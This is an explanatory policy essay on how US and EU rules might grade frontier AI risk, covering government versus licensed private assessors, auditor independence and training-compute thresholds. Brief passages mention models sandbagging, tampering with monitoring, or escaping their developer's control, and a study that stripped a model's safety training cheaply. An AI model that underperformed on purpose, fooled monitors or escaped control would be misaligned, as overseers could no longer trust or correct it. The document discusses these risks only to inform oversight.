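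The Secretary would also need good evidence, and the bill says little about where it would come from. Licensed assessors would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of identifying one. Developers would report serious incidents, and large developers would also send a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. If Commerce had published relevant testing methods, it would have to apply them before making its finding, but the bill does not require it to publish any. A government that relied on these reports would learn about a danger mostly from the company that created it or an assessor the company had hired.

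The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, would give a similar power to a different department. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Congress would have to reconcile the two bills, because the FRONTIER Act would make its section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could create an exception only by expressly referring to that section.

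### Who controls the government's assessor

A government assessor also answers to an administration. That administration could press its experts to grade models too low if it wanted its country's companies to win a race, or to grade one company's models too high if it had a grudge against that company.

CAISSI's recent history gives grounds for this worry. The Trump administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has since been acting director. By August, the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and members of Congress were asking why. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration will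 alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes.

The two officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Nobody has produced an example of a finding that officials altered. The centre also seems to have stopped publishing before the new reporting arrangement began, so the arrangement probably didn't cause the stop. But if an assessor publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has interfered.

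Some people think CAISI's new closeness to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs on $10 million a year. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more support. This argument deserves some weight, because an office that nobody listens to would not be much of a check on the industry. As of November, though, the centre had yet to see these benefits, and the vacancy and the silence were already real. More money would also leave the original problem in place, since the White House would be just as free to shelve any better findings a larger staff could produce.

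Decisions about models are also moving towards the security agencies. Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that this approach treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His objection applies to the NSA's role under the June order and under Gottheimer's bill. The NSA's classified knowledge qualifies it to judge a model but also makes it hard for the agency to explain its judgement, which weakens the argument from accountability.

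A statute could protect an assessor better than CAISSI is protected now, for example by giving its head a fixed term and the assessor a duty to publish. The FRONTIER Act includes only some of these protections. The Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue or withdraw an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. But Commerce would have to publish every final order with its reasons, apart from redactions, and send Congress any emergency order within three days, along with any technical assessment behind it.

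Those duties would expose a Secretary who used the power to punish a company. They would do less to expose a Secretary who ignored a danger, because the bill does not require Commerce to publish an explanation when it decides not to act. Outsiders would have to work out from the licensed assessors' redacted reports whether the Secretary had ignored a danger.

### The bills in the new Congress

Neither bill is likely to pass in its present form. The November 2026 elections gave the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

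Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The July version would block new state requirements for developers on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements covering AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes would add a government test before release.

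Gottheimer's bill would supply that test, and his party will control the committees that decide whether to take it up. He said in Washington on 17 November that he hoped to get a good bill through the House and work with partners in the Senate. Having Lawler as a co-sponsor may help, since most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and the Democrats have 56.

Both bills would then need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, far more than the Democrats have. Trump might accept emergency powers for his Commerce Secretary more readily than a mandatory review, since his June order explicitly ruled out compulsory approval of new models.

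## The case for licensed private assessors

A government can make safety levels binding without employing its own testers. It could license private firms to test the models and require developers to hire them. Officials would write the standards, decide which firms were qualified to apply them, and punish firms that did the work badly.

In 1865, a steam boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding a private association to inspect boilers, which became the first of the TÜV organisations that now check cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want AI companies to set up something similar before a disaster forces them to.

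### What private firms could offer

People who can test a frontier model well could usually get a job at the company that built it. Government pay scales make it hard for a public agency to hire them, but a private firm can pay market salaries and pass the cost on to developers.

Private firms can also specialise, as Apollo Research does in deception and SecureBio in biological risks. A lead assessor could bring in a different specialist for each danger, while a single agency would need all of them on its staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) favour private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. They also think a large pool of auditors would encourage new methods and make the system less vulnerable to a single point of failure.

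A large pool of assessors might also offer some protection from politics. A White House that wanted a finding softened would have to pressure several firms instead of one office like CAISI, though it could still pressure the body that licenses them.

Competition between firms is a more doubtful advantage, because it improves quality only if the customer wants quality. A developer that wants a low safety level, quickly and cheaply, will prefer a lenient assessor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary on the White House Accord, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Auditors gain from rules that keep out cheap rivals, but the argument is sound. A licence would set a minimum standard, and firms would have to compete on price and skill above it.

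### How a licence would work

American financial auditing is the usual model. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI.

First, a firm would apply for a licence. It would have to show that it had qualified staff, sound methods, good security and no conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers of certification, with endorsements for particular specialties. A firm could then be qualified to test for cyber capabilities but not biological ones.

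A licensed firm would have to follow standards on how much evidence it needs, how it stays independent and what it reports. In financial auditing, the PCAOB writes these standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves them. AI has no equivalent yet. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier systems. Until someone writes them, a licensing body could check that an assessor was honest and competent, but would struggle to tell whether the assessor had assigned a model the right safety level.

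The licensing body would then inspect the assessors. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the evidence supports the firm's opinion. In 2023, they found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. They pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still a poor result after two decades of inspections.

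Finally, the licensing body could fine a firm, bar individuals or withdraw the licence. This last penalty is hard to use when there are few firms. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2002 left only four large accounting firms in the world, and regulators have worried since about losing another. Even fewer organisations can assess frontier AI models, so removing one might leave nobody qualified to assess a particular danger.

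### Illinois requires audits, California regulates auditors

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026.

From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and whatever other material it reasonably needs, although the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy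 of the report.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois auditor checks compliance and does not decide a model's level. Developers define their own danger thresholds and assess their own models against them. An audit could still catch some wrongly assigned levels. Suppose a model reaches a threshold under its developer's framework if it scores above 85% on a certain test. If the model scored 90% and the developer ignored the result, the auditor would have to report that.

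Many thresholds depend on judgement. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold has no cutoff score, so an auditor who disagreed with the company about Claude Opus 5.5 would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken its own policy.

Illinois also does not license auditors. The act requires "demonstrated competence", but no state agency approves auditors in advance or inspects their work afterwards. In practice, the developer decides whether the firm it hires is competent.

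On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law. Registration is easy. An auditor must list its certifications, describe its services in up to 500 words and explain its procedures, but it doesn't have to pass a test.

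AB 1405 is stricter about what auditors do after they register. They can't audit their own work, or use staff who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep records for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency, which may investigate. The agency may remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. However, the law doesn't require routine inspections, so bad work could go unnoticed unless someone complains.

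Legislators also weakened one of the independence rules before the bill passed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so they could negotiate one the day after it ends.

The second law, SB 813, is closer to a true licence. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires applicants to show their qualifications and submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, and these must consider conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses, among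 other things.

Developers don't have to use these organisations, but doing so could help them in court. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, the fact that the model went through an audit under a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

AB 1405 covers only compliance audits. An organisation designated under SB 813 should have the skills to grade a model, but its grade would have no legal force. An earlier draft came closer to external grading because it would also have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly's *SB 813* analysis, but the final law omits that option.

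Illinois therefore guarantees auditors some customers, and California gives the state some control over who the auditors are. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would do both by having the federal government license and oversee verification organisations and requiring large frontier developers to hire them, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of whether such a system is feasible.

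### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill and shown it to members of Congress. Politico reported the terms on 16 October 2026, and a spokesperson then told Reuters that the bill reflected proposals Anthropic had published earlier in the year, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. If evaluators found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. No other department or official could stop its development or use.

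The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on about the same scale as the FRONTIER Act requires. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

The reported terms would not let evaluators set a model's safety level. Evaluators would judge whether a model was dangerous, which goes beyond checking compliance, but in effect they would only decide whether or not there was an emergency. A model graded one step too low would rarely qualify as an emergency, just as it would rarely qualify for an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

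The FRONTIER Act's assessors would also have to report within 72 hours, but the period would start when they identified the danger. If Politico's account is accurate, an evaluator under Anthropic's bill who found something alarming in the first week could wait until the assessment was over to report it.

The two bills also differ on who can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary issue an order and defend it afterwards, while Anthropic's draft makes the government persuade a judge first. A judge would be harder for an administration to pressure, but could take longer to act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws, including some of California's.

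### What different kinds of audit can establish

Audits vary so much in depth that "independently audited" means little by itself. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit provides. The levels apply to the audit, not the model, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards were very poor.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it could still miss | Rough cost | When it might be ready |
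|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system, mostly through an API (a connection for sending it requests), plus a few internal documents | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems; safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
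| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

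Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They made both the cost and readiness estimates in January 2026. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

AAL-1 is probably too weak for assigning a safety level. At that level, an auditor can run its own tests for dangerous abilities, and might report after three weeks that it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it, and it may miss abilities that only appear with better prompting, tools or fine-tuning, which are the ones most likely to decide a close case.

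An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's tests, examine the model with all its safeguards removed, and look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model). It would also check that the tested model was the one the company had deployed. METR's access at Anthropic looks roughly like AAL-2, since METR can use internal systems for an extended period. It falls short of AAL-3 because METR can't see the model's architecture.

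Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. Each certificate would name the model version, the safeguards and the type of release it covered. If a company then loosened its filters, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors still need to agree on how large a change has to be to affect the certificate.

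### Who picks and pays the assessor

The main objection to private assessors is that developers choose and pay them, so an assessor that gives unwelcome grades may not get another contract.

The rules in Illinois, California and Anthropic's draft stop a developer from paying more for a good result, but not from hiring a different assessor the next year. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and Koivula and Tlaie blame the fear of losing a valuable client for Andersen's failure to act on signs of fraud.

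The White House Accord leaves even more room for this because it sets no independence standards for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that under the Accord a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them. Desai's company sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the one-page text.

The best evidence on whether payment affects what auditors report comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some industrial plants there had to hire private auditors, certified by the state's pollution board, to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors routinely lied. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements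 put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

The researchers and the pollution board then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, they changed the rules in three ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.

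In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

This is unusually strong evidence because the plants were divided at random. It also suggests that certification isn't enough, since the auditors who lied were certified. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from better auditors.

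The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together. A safety level is also harder to check than a pollution reading. A second technician can measure the same chimney, but two teams assessing Claude Opus 5.5 might disagree in good faith about whether it could replace a rare expert. The Gujarat rules would therefore be more useful for the measurements behind a level than for the final judgement.

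### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulation is a warning against delegating too much. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then in 2016 extended it to low speeds and gave it much more control over the tail. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not.

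A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. Faulty sensor readings later triggered MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

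Boeing's own employees approved its designs, and in a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded said they perceived undue pressure. Boeing's case is therefore a stronger argument against leaving decisions to developers than against using outside firms, whose staff would at least have a different employer.

But two of the FAA's problems could easily recur with licensed assessors. First, MCAS became more dangerous after the FAA first considered it, and the people who needed to know were not told. The same could happen with an AI model, whose tools and filters can change much faster than an aircraft. Second, the FAA had delegated so much of the work that it was poorly placed to notice what it was missing. A government that licensed private assessors would still need enough experts of its own to question their findings, so licensing would not fully solve the problem of government salaries.

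After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress let the FAA continue to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and penalises managers who put pressure on them. This suggests Congress thought the FAA could not certify aircraft without the industry's engineers, and AI regulators may well be in the same position.

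### Remedies and what they cost

Brundage and colleagues think someone other than the audited company must pay for audits at AAL-3. They don't recommend a particular alternative because there is so little evidence, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Neither the state laws described here nor Anthropic's draft shifts payment away from the developer.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a pooled fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million for a top company. Even $10 million would probably cover an AAL-3 audit, so the financial cost is modest.

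Keeping the fund independent would be harder. Koivula and Tlaie want a non-profit to run it, but they also want the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers founded, to bring the members together and provide the initial funding. A company that disliked its assessment could stop contributing. A law could make the payments compulsory, but it would cause a political fight over the levy.

A regulator could also assign assessors to developers, as in Gujarat. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient firm, but random assignment won't achieve much if, for example, only two organisations can properly assess biological risks. Newly assigned assessors would also need time to learn a company's systems, and developers would worry about assessors who had just come from a competitor. Koivula and Tlaie would accept some of these drawbacks, since they want assessors to rotate after a set period.

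Insurers could pay for the assessments instead. An insurer that has to cover a disaster wants an accurate assessment, so its interests are closer to the public's. But it can't easily price the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened and might affect the whole world at once. Developers would also need to be legally liable for the harm, or they would have little reason to buy the insurance.

Stricter independence rules would cost little money but would reduce the number of qualified people available to do assessments. Rules in other industries often bar auditors from getting more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI assessors could meet such a limit with so few possible clients. Requiring long gaps between working for a developer and auditing one would exclude many of the people who know the most. Brundage and colleagues suggest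 letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no shares in the company.

Repeat checks may be the best value of these remedies, because they need neither a large pool of assessors nor a new way to pay them. A regulator could send a second team to redo a random sample of the first team's tests. On the estimates above, repeating an entire AAL-1 assessment would cost another $300,000 to $600,000, and repeating part of one should cost less. The developer would have to give the second team access to an unreleased model, and the regulator would need the legal power to require this.

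## The case for classifying by training compute instead

Developers, officials and private assessors would all have to judge how dangerous a model is, and careful people can disagree about that. A rule based on training compute would avoid that judgement. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A law could put every model above a certain total in a higher class, and disputes would then mostly be about whether the total was calculated correctly.

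Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so training compute gives some indication of how dangerous a model is. It is also relatively easy to measure, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. Outsiders can check the total against records of chips and electricity, without needing the model, its weights or any hazardous test results.

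### The arithmetic

For large language models of the standard design, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

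A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The same model can therefore be in the EU's higher class and fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

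The formula needs more care with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. A regulator would need to know the model's design to see why the first figure is correct.

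### How the EU turns a number into a class

Under the AI Act, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet this test. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence.

Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that they will. The Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so they can give notice before the model exists. They must then test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A July 2026 law delayed other parts of the AI Act but left these duties on their original timetable, as the National Law Review reported.

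The Commission can also add a model below the compute threshold to the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, whom it appointed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Total training compute is hard to define because developers do much more than train a model once on text. The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

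| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
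| | Research that only taught the staff something |

All later development by the same company counts as part of the same model, so a model can cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold after its release. Compute estimates may be off by 30%, so a developer that declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have a model at 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

When another company modifies a model, it takes on a developer's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. As a guide, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. The Commission admits that few modifications may reach this threshold today.

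A modification can make a model dangerous while using very little compute. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Compute is therefore a poor guide to whether a modification made a model dangerous, although it is a reasonable guide to how much work went into it.

### What a regulator could check

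A regulator would start with the developer's declaration of parameters, tokens and method. It could redo the multiplication in a minute, but a developer that wanted to stay below the line could lie about the inputs. The Commission's second formula provides a cross-check because it uses the hardware instead:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP equals N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that speed they achieved. Suppose the developer of a 400-billion-parameter model used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train it on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, at 40% of that peak. Training would take about 66 days. If the developer had declared only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, training should have taken about 16 days.

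Cloud records could expose this discrepancy. A cloud company bills customers for the chips they rent and the hours they use, and it has little reason to help a customer hide a training run. But a developer could spread its work over several providers, and the largest developers own many of their chips.

A regulator could use sales records and inspections to count the chips in a company's own data centres. This would give an upper limit on the compute available for training, but the company may also use the same chips to run research experiments or answer customers' questions. The limit also depends on the number format, because an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts both kinds of operation equally.

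Electricity use is a cruder check, but it is hard to fake. At 700 watts each, the 16,000 chips would use about 18 gigawatt-hours over 66 days, not counting cooling and other equipment. A regulator could compare that figure with the site's meter readings to confirm that the chips were busy, but could not tell from the readings whether they were training a model or serving one.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were processing, and inspectors would compare snapshots from a sample of chips with the developer's training records. This would link the compute to a particular model, but would need new firmware and a reliable register of who owns the chips.

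With the simpler records, a regulator could probably catch a developer that understated its total by a factor of four. It would struggle to catch one that understated it by 20%, especially since honest estimates can be off by 30%. A developer near the threshold might therefore underreport slightly without being caught, though any fixed threshold creates some arbitrary cases near it.

### How quickly the line goes out of date

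A bigger problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of nearly three each year, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3 across the interval.

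Other estimates vary a lot. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the past gain appeared only in large models. They tested the main innovations on small models and, even with generous allowances for the rest, could account for less than a 100-fold improvement out of an estimated 22,000-fold. If they are right, small models have improved much more slowly than the average suggests.

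The table starts from 10^25 FLOP in the first year and shows how much compute would give the same performance in later years if the amount needed fell by a factor of three or six each year. The factor of six is slightly above the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

| Years after setting the line | Compute needed at 3 times a year | Compute needed at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
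| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold a year, a fixed threshold is ten times too high after about 25 months. If it falls sixfold a year, this takes about 15 months. EU lawmakers agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, so the last row describes December 2026. At the faster rate, a model as capable as those they had in mind would by then need less than 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's guide for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

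This suggests that the EU should lower its threshold, but there is a good argument for raising it. The AI Act defines the systemic-risk class by comparison with the most advanced models, which have improved greatly since 2023. Many models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are no longer near the frontier. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

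Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on which models it is meant to cover. It has to fall as training becomes more efficient if it should cover every model with a fixed level of dangerous ability, but rise as developers spend more if it should cover only the leading models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary. Experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, Bertuzzi reported, but the Commission had not committed to one.

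### Capability that the total misses

A regulator that updated the compute threshold every year could still have trouble classifying models, because two models trained with the same amount of compute can have very different abilities. Sometimes the model trained with less compute is more capable.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI publishes neither figure, so this is an outside estimate. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found it could gain more from extra training on a smaller model than from building another very large one.

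GPT-5 was nevertheless the more capable model, and OpenAI graded it as more dangerous. The company treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It had rated GPT-4.5 Medium, but under an earlier version of its framework, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, if Epoch is right, levels based only on compute would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

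Much of the extra training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer rewards the successful attempts. This can make a model much more capable with little additional compute. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, starting from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, and the model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. By DeepSeek's figures, this took about 4% of the chip time it had spent on V3. R1, the finished version, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests in January 2025. Its total training compute was far below both the EU and American thresholds.

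Reinforcement learning also makes the simple formula unreliable. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers, keeps the best ten and trains on those once. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. For each token it keeps, the developer generates ten and trains on one, which takes about 26 operations per parameter. A regulator that applied 6 × P × D to the final training data would count less than a quarter of that compute. Under the Commission's rules, the compute used to generate the discarded answers also counts, but the regulator would need records of them.

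Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates a more serious gap. It passes on some of the large model's ability using a fraction of the compute. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, and it scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the large model that generated it. A company could therefore build a very large model for internal use and sell a smaller one, trained on its outputs, that stays below the threshold.

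Training compute also excludes the computing a model uses when it runs. A model often does better if it can reason for longer or make more attempts. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Its training compute was the same both times. An attacker with a large budget could therefore get more out of a model than one would expect from its training compute.

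Sara Hooker concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly for compute thresholds to work well. This seems right as a criticism of using compute to assign a safety level.

### A first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly want to use them to identify models that need closer scrutiny, not to assign safety levels. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using training compute this way and basing the choice of safeguards on tests and risk assessments. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise treats compute as an initial filter for scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security. It adds that compute thresholds and capability thresholds "are not substitutes for each other".

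A training-compute threshold used as a filter doesn't have to classify every model correctly, as long as the next stage can correct its mistakes. A harmless model above the threshold gives its developer some extra tests and paperwork, but a dangerous model below it may never be examined. The second mistake is usually worse, so the threshold should be set fairly low.

But a low compute threshold also has a drawback, because few people can test frontier models well. If tens of models pass the threshold, an assessor will need other evidence to choose which ones to test. It could use benchmark scores, but that would bring back some of the judgement the compute rule was meant to avoid.

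The EU's power to designate models below the compute threshold would help with cases like R1, but someone first has to notice the model and show that its capabilities are equivalent to those of the leading models. An outside researcher could do this soon after release if the weights are public. The Commission might never hear about a model that a company uses only internally, unless the company or an employee reported it.

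### Counting money instead

Rules can also filter by the developer's revenue. SB 53 defines a frontier model by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including revenue from affiliated companies. Illinois uses the same revenue threshold for its audits. Accountants already check revenue, and better training methods don't make a revenue threshold obsolete.

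A company-based rule can also cover everything the company builds, including distilled models and models it never releases. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating large developers instead of individual models, with rules triggered by measures such as a company's spending on AI research and development.

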